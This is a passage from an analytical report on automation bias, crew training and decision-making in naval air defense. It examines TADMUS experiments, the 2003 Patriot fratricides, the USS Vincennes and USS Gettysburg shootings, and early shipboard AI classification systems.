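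Eight experienced teams tried the prototype in a simulated combat information center. Each team ran two scenarios with it and two with only the existing displays, for a total of 32 runs. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, in which many contacts appeared in a short time and the intent of some was unclear. At set times, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

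Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but there was no clear difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous tracks were obvious by then. Teams were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against an imminent threat when they used the prototype. They warned aircraft or illuminated them with radar about as often with the prototype as without it. This result is hard to interpret because holding back from an ambiguous aircraft may be good judgment.

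The teams also talked less. They passed on less sensor data by voice because the officers could read it themselves. The published test statistic implies a moderate effect, about half a standard deviation (2.16/√16 ≈ 0.54). Around a fifth of messages were attempts to clear up confusion, and fewer of these concerned speeds, heights, radar signals and identities when teams used the prototype.

This is good evidence that a display can help officers notice danger sooner, but weaker evidence that it prevents mistaken shootings, because the researchers did not report how often teams fired at innocent aircraft. The result for defensive actions also relied on experts scoring the teams with a version of an index. Johnston, Paris and Smith later acknowledged in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that getting raters to agree on the index had been a major challenge.

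### Training a team to speak before anyone asks

The program's training experiments dealt with how the team shares information. A tactical action officer can ask the identification supervisor whether an aircraft has answered an IFF challenge when the workload is light, but there may be no time to ask when it is heavy. The supervisor then has to anticipate the question, which researchers call implicit coordination.

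In one method, the tactical action officer regularly gave the team an assessment of the situation, and the others needed to report only what differed from it. This could make it easier for a junior sailor to raise a doubt, since the officer has in effect asked for objections. It could also spread a mistaken assessment to the whole team if nobody has evidence against it, or if those who do are unwilling to mention it.

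Serfaty (1996), in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*, reports that tactical adaptation and coordination training significantly improved performance in an experiment with 60 officers in teams of five, especially under high stress. Green (1994), a participant at one of the two sites, analyzed the six teams there in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*. Two teams had no special training, two had the basic training, and two had the basic training and also practiced regular assessments. Green agreed that training helped but found no conclusive effect of stress. With only two teams in each condition, one unusually good team could have changed the result considerably.

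Later researchers tried to improve the discussion after an exercise, in which Navy teams usually went through events in order with limited participation from the sailors. In guided self-correction, team members instead review their own teamwork against a model of what expert teams do. According to *Guided team self-correction* (2008), this method gave teams a more accurate understanding of teamwork in a study of 25 teams, and led to better teamwork and results in a study of 13.

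Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. The training included cases in which the rules create a problem. Under one set of rules, a ship could not warn an approaching aircraft until it had confirmed that the aircraft had left its own country's airspace. In a narrow gulf, the aircraft might already be close enough to fire by then. Instructors could pause a replay at that moment and ask the team what it would do next time.

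The trained teams would spend two days on the experiment and the other teams one, so extra practice might explain part of any improvement. The design also could not separate the effect of the display from that of the training, although five earlier teams had used the display alone.

### Taking advice from an AI

More recent experiments examine automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

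Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. Like the cadets, the civilians were no older than 25 and had attended university. Each participant saw ten partly obscured pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shapes of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile.

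In most trials, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether the advice was correct. Both groups changed their answers most often when the adviser was an AI described as thoroughly tested. Among the civilians, however, the differences between advisers were not statistically significant.

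Cadets changed 14% of their answers and civilians 23%. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the cadets were better at judging how much to trust the software. But the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing.

A person with no automation bias at all would still change some answers. Suppose that half the advice is correct, and that people change an answer only when it is wrong and the advice is right. If their first answers are right with probability a, they should change a share of

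(1 − a) × 0.5

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Answers an unbiased person would change | 11.5% | 24% |
| Answers the group changed | 14% | 23% |

The calculation assumes that people did as well in the test as in practice, although the test was harder. Even so, it shows that differences in skill at recognizing aircraft could account for most of the nine-point gap. The cadets may have resisted bad advice better, but the overall switching rates are not enough to show it. The civilians also took part in 2022, whereas the cadets took part in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar.

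In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they felt more favorable towards AI. An operator on a warship may likewise be less likely to correct a wrong identification if they can accept it with one button but need several steps to change it.

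Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. This effect can cancel out the benefit of more accurate software. Suppose one system mislabels 10 tracks in 1,000 and its wary operators catch 80% of the mistakes, so two get through. A better system mislabels only five, but its operators trust it more and catch only half, so two or three get through, no fewer than with the first system.

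People can also blame the wrong piece of software after a failure. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 video game players each commanded a simulated carrier group with five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the carrier, and another recommended how many to send to attack the enemy carrier. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defense adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived.

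After a bad game, players who kept much the same defense often delayed their attacks instead, a change that had less effect on the score. They also became more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins, a moderate effect (r = 0.30). However, players who had been defending in the way the adviser favored often did change their strategy after a loss. Similarly, if a missile got through a warship's defenses, the crew might start firing more interceptors at each threat when the fault was in the software that ranked the threats.

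None of these experiments compared crews that approve every shot with crews that supervise automatic fire. The best-documented case of supervised automatic fire going wrong comes from an army.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts only 11 engagements, including these two. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

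Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where tracks are much easier to misclassify. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but in 1991 it needed that mode's speed against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley argues that apparent success then made the Army complacent. It came to trust the automatic mode while training operators less and assigning less experienced people to crews.

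The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. Afterwards, commanders had crews keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot. In Hawley's account, the F-18 was shot down despite this precaution:

1. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
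2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare.
3. The firing units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the expected target. There was no ballistic missile, and it homed in on the F-18 instead.

The standby order meant that a person had to decide on every launch. But the director either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and so made that decision without realizing it. A similar mistake is possible on an Aegis ship. If the system is in an automatic mode and a track already meets a firing rule, a sailor who turns the Fire Inhibit Switch only to get ready may launch a missile.

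An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Why supervision takes more skill

Hawley argues that a more automated system needs operators with more expertise. Unlike an operator who handles every engagement, a supervisor practices very little of the job, yet has to notice when the software is wrong, work out why, and take over within seconds. That requires a detailed understanding of how the software reaches its conclusions, as well as the ability to do the job without it.

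Patriot training consisted largely of rote drills, and operators qualified by completing the steps correctly. Such drills prepare people for situations their instructors have foreseen, which are often the ones the software can already handle. Hawley calls operators trained this way "brittle", the same word he uses for software that fails in unusual situations.

Vigilance was the other weakness. After the shootings, Major General Michael Vane asked how a crew could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley answers that people are very poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and that when one happens they need time to understand the situation again. He considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and thinks official requirements for human control have sometimes meant little more than having someone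 in the seat.

The Army later added checks before firing, taught trainees to question the system's identifications, and included cases like those of 2003 in their courses. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley writes that similar mistakes continued in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

*Patriot Wars* is Hawley's personal account, and he had warned the Army in 1992, so he had reason to see the shootings as confirming his view. Two incidents are also not enough to estimate how often supervision fails, or how many mistakes a crew in semi-automatic mode would have made. However, the Army's own board shared his criticism of rote drills, and the later tests suggest that the problem went beyond two unlucky crews. Hawley does not want to abandon automation, because he thinks operators who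 intervened too much during a large missile raid could be overwhelmed.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Officers tend to keep their first judgment, so it makes sense to show them the evidence for and against an identification. Officers in the TADMUS experiment rated the display's list of evidence highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. But Morrison and colleagues could not measure the effect of each part of the display separately, and the officers mostly used the parts that gave quick facts about a track. The list of evidence may help most when a crew has a few minutes to think, as with a slow aircraft at high altitude.

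Explanations generated by the software have had less encouraging results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in which the most effective designs made people check the output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Research reviewed by Parakh and Feigh also suggests that explanations can reinforce what people already believe. For example, an operator who already suspects an attack may take "No IFF reply, closing fast" as convincing evidence of one, although it also accurately describes many airliners.

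Forced confirmation, in which the system will not proceed until a person agrees, depends on how well that person checks the decision. The standby order for Patriot was a remedy of this kind, and it failed because one action both prepared the launchers and released the missile. A separate command to fire, naming the track, would have given the director a chance to notice the misunderstanding, but someone would still have had to compare the track with other evidence to discover that it was not a real ballistic missile. Operators could be required to identify a contact before seeing the software's label, much as Kahn's participants answered before they received advice, but that experiment did not test whether answering first reduces bias.

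Training has the best experimental support of the four, since several studies of military teams found improvements in teamwork or performance. These studies did not test whether trained teams were better at catching an automated system's mistakes. Hawley's proposal to train operators on difficult cases, including ones where the software is wrong, is meant to teach that skill, but it rests mainly on his experience with Patriot. It also takes more resources than a new screen, because crews need time to practice and must stay in the job long enough to use what they learn.

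### How far a simulator can stand in for combat

Experiments on students and gamers may overstate how readily professionals would follow a machine. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that did find bias among such experts. Many of the other participants were online workers with little knowledge of the task and little reason to take care over it.

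Short experiments may also overstate how well people would perform on a long watch. A participant who knows something will happen in the next half hour stays alert, while a real crew may wait for weeks. The Patriot operators were professionals doing their own job, and they still relied too heavily on the system. The TADMUS teams are the closest match to a warship's crew, but their busy scenarios tested overload more than boredom, and no lives were at stake.

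Exercises at sea provide little evidence of how crews perform under heavy attack. In *Modeling of Cognitive Loading aboard Naval Surface Combatants* (Iversen and DiVita, 2019), two US Navy researchers write that fleet exercises usually present one or two realistic threats at a time, while a capable enemy might send five or six. The targets also do not match the speed and behavior of real missiles. Plotting how a crew's performance falls as raids get harder would require tens to hundreds of results, but existing exercises may supply only one or two a year and have no equipment for recording what the crew did. The researchers propose simulating the crew on a computer to find where it becomes overloaded, then checking the predictions in experiments with real operators.

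## Two mistaken shootings: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Official investigators have reconstructed two fights in which American cruisers fired at aircraft that posed no threat. On July 3, 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. On December 22, 2024, USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one, whose crew ejected. Both ships had Aegis, and both had a human in the loop, since each captain decided to fire. In each case, someone in the force had information that could have prevented the shot.

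### USS Stark and the opposite mistake

The captain of Vincennes had good reason to fear waiting too long. On May 17, 1987, the crew of an American radar aircraft reported an Iraqi fighter to the frigate USS Stark, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis (Dotterway, 1992). Stark did not engage the fighter, and its two Exocet missiles killed 37 sailors.

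The United States then revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the change in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Captains did not have to wait to be shot at, and they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. A notice to pilots warned that aircraft failing to identify themselves might be at risk.

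Stark's crew failed to fire at an attacker, and Vincennes's crew fired at an airliner. Unless crews get better evidence, making one of these errors less likely makes the other more likely. Suppose a captain thinks there is a 30% chance that an aircraft is hostile. If losing the ship and destroying an airliner seem equally bad, the threshold for firing is 50% under the earlier formula, so the captain should hold fire. If the memory of Stark makes losing the ship seem three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and the same evidence justifies firing.

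### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation into the Vincennes shooting. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded every track and many of the operators' button presses. The tapes did not record what the captain and his senior advisers had on their displays, and nobody had recorded the ship's internal voice circuits. The evidence about what people said comes mainly from memory, so it is much weaker than the evidence about what the sensors measured.

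That morning, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships, and one group fired at Vincennes's helicopter. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats at 10:13 local time. Four minutes later Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's air force. The U.S. Department of Defense report gives this sequence, with distances in nautical miles:

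| Time | Airliner's distance | Altitude in the ship's data | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | Just after takeoff | An operator labeled the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reported an F-14's IFF code |
| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | Vincennes told the flagship it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
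| 10:22 | 20 miles | About 10,000 feet | The captain held fire and had a fire control radar illuminate the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude began soon afterwards |
| 10:24 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | The ship launched two missiles |
| 10:24 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The surface fight continued throughout. At 10:20 one of the ship's two guns jammed, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from desks in the combat information center, and the lights in the large displays flickered.

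Captain Will Rogers was mostly watching the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. Fogarty estimated that Rogers became aware of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought Rogers had less than a minute to make the decision. The radar had given the ship about seven minutes of warning, but nearly half of that had passed before Rogers began to consider the aircraft.

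Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited because his crew had detected no radar signals from an F-14. This gave the airliner about another minute and a half. At its speed of about 380 knots, waiting until it was five miles away would have added roughly 47 seconds. But Iran had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, so an attacker carrying them would already have been close enough to launch.

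### How an airliner acquired an F-14's code

The mistaken identification began with a device that displayed IFF replies. It accepted replies only from a chosen distance, called the range gate. When an operator selected a track, the gate moved to that track's position but did not follow the aircraft afterwards, so the operator had to move it by hand.

The identification supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew towards the ship while the gate stayed near the airfield. The supervisor saw Mode 2 code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. By then the airliner was about 13 miles closer to the ship than when the radar first detected it. The reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because in that day's weather a layer of air near the sea could carry radio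 signals unusually far.

Flight 655 had no Mode 2 equipment. It was transmitting the civil code 6760 in Mode 3, the only code the ship's main computer recorded for it. But another operator labeled its track "F-14" on the large screens, so a single reading on one operator's device looked to everyone else like an established identification.

The crew did consider that the aircraft might be an airliner. The supervisor checked the airline timetable when the track appeared, but the flight had taken off 27 minutes late. At about 10:21 one officer saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room questioned the identification.

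The crew's tests could not distinguish an airliner from a determined attacker, because an airliner that noticed none of the warnings would also keep flying towards the ship. Vincennes broadcast warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies, and some of the military ones addressed an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency. Even a pilot who was listening would have had to recognize his own aircraft from a course, speed and position. Illuminating an aircraft with a fire control radar might alarm a fighter pilot, but airliners normally have no equipment to detect the beam.

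### A climbing aircraft that people called a diving one

The tapes show that the airliner climbed continuously until the missile hit. But when it was about 15 miles away, Rogers began hearing from the tactical information coordinator, who managed the ship's tracks, that it was descending. By Crist's account, the reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile. Several watchstanders later remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired its missiles, roughly 5,000 feet below its true altitude.

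Rogers relied on an experienced officer beside him to evaluate the air threat. The officer passed on the reports of a descent, although a readout on his own console would have shown the altitude. He testified that he had reacted to people he thought reliable. Crist objected that the officer never checked their reports, even as they grew louder and more agitated.

Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment": once the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted information that did not fit. Fogarty also thought that the coordinator might have confused the aircraft's distance with its altitude, or that listeners had mistaken reports of one for the other. Some of the figures could also be errors of memory, since the airliner was at 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

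### One track number, two aircraft

Rogers later offered another explanation, which Dotterway examined in her thesis after interviewing him. It involves the automatic correlation that merges duplicate tracks on a data link:

1. Vincennes gave the airliner track number 4474.
2. The frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft over Link 11 as 4131.
3. Aegis merged the two tracks, kept 4131, and released 4474 for use elsewhere. It did not alert the operators.
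4. The destroyer USS Spruance gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman. The British destroyer HMS Manchester then relayed that track to Vincennes.
5. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number and read out the A-6's height and speed.

Fogarty's timeline partly supports this account. At about 10:22, one console operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two watchstanders later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 to 450 knots, which is much closer to the A-6's speed than to the airliner's.

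But the operator's readout would also have shown a distance of 110 miles, and an aircraft's altitude changes little in five seconds. The coordinator remembered giving a range and altitude for every mile after the aircraft came within 11 miles, so he must have been following at least the airliner's range. Something else must have kept the mistake going, even if the swapped number started it.

Fogarty concluded that no Link 11 "track crossover" had occurred, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That does not rule out Rogers's explanation, which concerns track number 4474 passing from one aircraft to another. Dotterway compared the witnesses' recollections with the ship's data and found support for Rogers's explanation, but her comparison depends on memories of a few very confused minutes. Rogers himself described the track number as only one piece of the puzzle.

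### Did Aegis work as designed?

Fogarty found that Aegis "functioned as designed". He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The tapes support Fogarty's finding, since the radar tracked the airliner accurately and the main computer never recorded the airliner's identification code as an F-14's.

The design was part of the problem, however. The range gate did not move with the aircraft. The large screens in front of the captain could not display altitude, so an officer had to look down at a smaller readout, remember the number, and look again to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. If Rogers's account is right, the system also changed a track's number while people were using the old one aloud.

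Crowe made a similar criticism of the displays after he and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci visited a mock-up of the system. He wanted the most important information on the large screen so officers would not have to keep shifting their attention. He also pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a range gate that would follow the selected track. He also proposed missile exercises in which some drones flew like airliners near simulated attackers. His call for research into stress in combat information centers led to the TADMUS experiments on displays and team training.

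The senior officers disagreed about whether correct information would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that the altitude or the F-14 code had determined the outcome. In his view, Rogers still had very little time to decide what to do about an unidentified aircraft that had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at him during a surface fight, was emitting no radar signals that would identify it, and was ignoring warnings.

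Most of these facts fit an airliner equally well. Vincennes had maneuvered to within a mile of the center of the airway, so any airliner using that route would have flown toward it. Crowe was right that a climbing aircraft could still attack. But without the F-14 label and the reports of a descent, Rogers would have had a much weaker case for firing on an unidentified aircraft that was climbing along an airway and transmitting a civil code.

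Recent experience was also a misleading guide for the crew. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. By contrast, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control center in a single week that July. A crew judging by the aircraft it usually challenged, rather than by all the traffic over the Gulf, would expect a military aircraft instead of an airliner.

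### The flagship and USS Sides

Rogers told his superior what he intended to do. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, aboard the flagship in Bahrain, authorized it but ordered Rogers to warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable live data link, so he could not check the aircraft's identification or altitude.

USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, had its own radar track of the aircraft. Its captain noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet, judged it a "non-threat", and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. Fogarty recorded the captain's reasons: the aircraft would pass clear of Sides, F-14s had limited ability to attack ships, nobody had detected a threatening radar, and earlier flights had been harmless. The captain may still have thought it was an F-14, although his judgment is often taken to mean that he recognized an airliner.

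Members of his crew came closer to the truth, identifying the aircraft as a "Haj flight", the crews' name for this regular airline service. One recalled that he and a shipmate had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft in the minute before the launch.

The published U.S. Department of Defense report records no message from Sides that passed either judgment to Vincennes. Sides did broadcast the last civil warning and, unlike Vincennes, addressed the aircraft by its code, 6760. The crew of Sides may have been reluctant to contradict a cruiser with a better radar, especially because Vincennes had taken command of Sides only about three minutes before the launch.

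Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had advised Rogers on the air threat, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and Carlucci agreed.

### Gettysburg's missing friends

Gettysburg had newer equipment than Vincennes. It was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernization, including upgrades to its air defenses, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. The ship was also responsible for the air defense of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its strike group.

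The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its command investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and other news reports quote it at length. The investigators traced many of the problems to the weeks before the shooting. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It reached the Red Sea on December 18, 2024, three days before Truman launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. TWZ reports that the ship's staff took no part in planning those strikes, and the air wing's briefing on air defense did not reach every unit involved.

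Gettysburg's IFF had several intermittent faults. Old replies stayed on the screen, some encrypted Mode 5 replies did not appear, and others failed to match tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability. The crew did not report these faults properly up the chain of command. Link 16, which should have shown where the American aircraft were, had also been deteriorating for weeks.

These events led up to the shooting, in Greenwich time:

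| Time on December 21 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | Truman launched its planned strikes |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 was down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis attacked sooner than expected, and the carrier reassigned some strike aircraft to air defense |
| Until shortly before the shooting | Gettysburg reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land |
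| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s |
| Until about 23:30 | The carrier's watch gave no order to stop |

The strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the shooting, according to a US official cited in *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Watchstanders aboard Gettysburg believed that all the American aircraft had landed. They had labeled the two jets still in the air "unknown" instead of friendly, and then identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead might have helped, but its radar also had problems.

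The first F/A-18 was a tanker returning to the carrier. Its crew saw the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second F/A-18 lit their afterburners and watched the second missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

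### Five minutes without an order

Under command by negation, the admiral's staff aboard Truman could overrule Gettysburg. The staff's first sign of trouble came at 23:25, when the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a contact that Gettysburg's crew had called a missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us."

The officer in charge of the carrier's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The Gettysburg launched its two missiles within about a minute of each other, and both were in the air by 23:30, so an order then could not have stopped either. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that an order after the first launch might have prevented the second, and that the investigators found the admiral should have intervened to stop it.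 The delay also left the third F/A-18 in danger.

According to TWZ, there were calls to cease fire, but people aboard Gettysburg either ignored or did not hear them. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes that a woman on the carrier said over the air defense circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough for others to notice. His account, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* (Station HYPO), came out before the investigation and draws on unnamed sources, so its details are less certain than the official findings.

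Eyer also describes missed chances aboard the cruiser. One operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter operation. The ship then shut down part of its radar, and when the jet reappeared, someone misidentified it as an incoming missile. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar signals but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer.

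### A safety check that software could defeat

Gettysburg had a safeguard against shooting down friendly aircraft. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before any missile launch and blocks the shot if it receives a valid reply. He says the software had undisclosed faults that sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, the position reports that friendly aircraft send over Link 16, and reports identifying an aircraft by its radar.

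A single fault that delays all three sources can make them miss the same aircraft, which removes most of the benefit of having three.

Such failures are especially dangerous under the rule Eyer describes for that night, which was to destroy anything the ships had not positively identified as friendly. This rule makes sense during a missile attack if friendly aircraft can reliably identify themselves. When the equipment fails, the ship receives no reply from an American jet and treats it as a target.

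The official findings support part of Eyer's account. Investigators listed failures in IFF and in the Link 16 position reports, and a senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was not limited to Gettysburg or even to cruisers. The Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies by December 2025, and it also began 15 training initiatives. However, Eyer's claim that the engagement was "inevitable" once these faults had combined is hard to reconcile with his own examples of operators who could have stopped it. The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting.

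The investigators also found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent," as quoted by Task & Purpose, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. He had lost situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) adds that the crew lacked "forceful backup," the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone is making a mistake. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, acknowledged that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

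The captain left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him of command, while Eyer writes that the captain handed over command in a change of command and was not fired. The Navy has not published what action it took against anyone involved.

### Where each decision went wrong

The two captains made similar mistakes, but the information failed them at different points.

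| | Vincennes | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| What the sensors recorded | A climbing aircraft with a civil code | Returning jets, with gaps in radar coverage and IFF replies |
| What the system displayed | An "F-14" label that an operator had entered, with altitude only on smaller readouts | Jets labeled "unknown", then as cruise missiles |
| What people said | "F-14" and "descending", and once "possible" commercial aircraft | Warnings that the jets were friendly, which did not get through |
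| What the captain believed | An F-14 was attacking | Cruise missiles were approaching |
| Who else might have stopped it | The captain's air adviser, the flagship, or USS Sides | Watchstanders, the carrier's watch, or the admiral |

On Vincennes, the computer had the aircraft's correct altitude and civilian transponder code, but the crew misidentified the aircraft and misreported its direction of flight. On Gettysburg, the equipment also failed to show the crew some of the information they needed. Telling the captain to trust the computer would have helped in 1988 but might have made things worse in 2024.

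In both cases, the crew misidentified aircraft and then took their normal behavior as evidence of an attack. A routine flight along an airway looked like an F-14 approaching Vincennes, and jets returning to their carrier looked like missiles flying towards it. Someone also voiced doubt in each case. The officer on Vincennes who suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft got a raised hand in reply, and the person on the carrier's radio circuit apparently got no reply.

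The investigators judged the captains differently, partly because they used different standards. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used, and found that he had. The Gettysburg investigators measured the captain's decision against all the information available to him, and found it wrong. Rogers might have fared worse by that second standard, because accurate altitude data was available a few feet away.

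### What better automation would have changed

A few modest features could have broken the chain of errors on Vincennes while leaving the decision to the crew. A range gate that followed the track would probably have prevented the F-14 identification. An arrow on the large screen showing that the aircraft was climbing would have let everyone see that the coordinator was wrong. An alert that track 4474 had become 4131 would have removed one possible source of confusion.

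Software could not have proved that the aircraft was harmless. Iranian military aircraft had sometimes transmitted civil codes and followed airways, so a program that cleared every aircraft doing so could have let an attacker through. Letting Aegis fire by itself would not necessarily have saved the airliner either. Aegis would have spared it under a rule to engage only low, fast aircraft, but under a rule to engage any "unknown assumed enemy" that came within 20 miles, it would have shot the airliner down about a minute and a half before Rogers did.

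Gettysburg's crew needed working software and a clear warning when it failed. A display could have warned the new watch that some friendly aircraft might not appear as friendly. The computer could also have compared the number of aircraft launched with the number landed, and shown that several were still in the air. That count would have to reach the cruiser without using the failing link, even if an operator on the carrier had to read it out by voice.

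More autonomy would have been risky aboard Gettysburg, because software that fired at anything labeled as a missile would also have fired at the jets, and no watchstander would have had a chance to object. Better software alone would not have given the crew more than seven days out of 45 with their strike group, nor would it have made an officer on the carrier order a cease-fire after hearing a pilot ask the ship to stop shooting.

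## AI in naval combat management systems

Crews can read and change their doctrine statements, but even the makers of a machine learning model may be unable to explain why it labeled a track hostile or harmless. By late 2026 the US Navy had placed an order for such a model to recognize ships in camera images, and American commanders had used AI to sort through intelligence during a war. Public evidence on shipboard AI that recommends weapons comes mainly from laboratories, trials and plans.

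### From ship's camera to headquarters

Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports an October 2026 production contract for Applied Intuition's Intelligent Perception System. The system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels. It warns the bridge about vessels on dangerous courses and shows the combat information center what each vessel is and where it will probably go next. None of these functions involves choosing a weapon, but a crew deciding whether a small boat is attacking might well rely on the system's classification.

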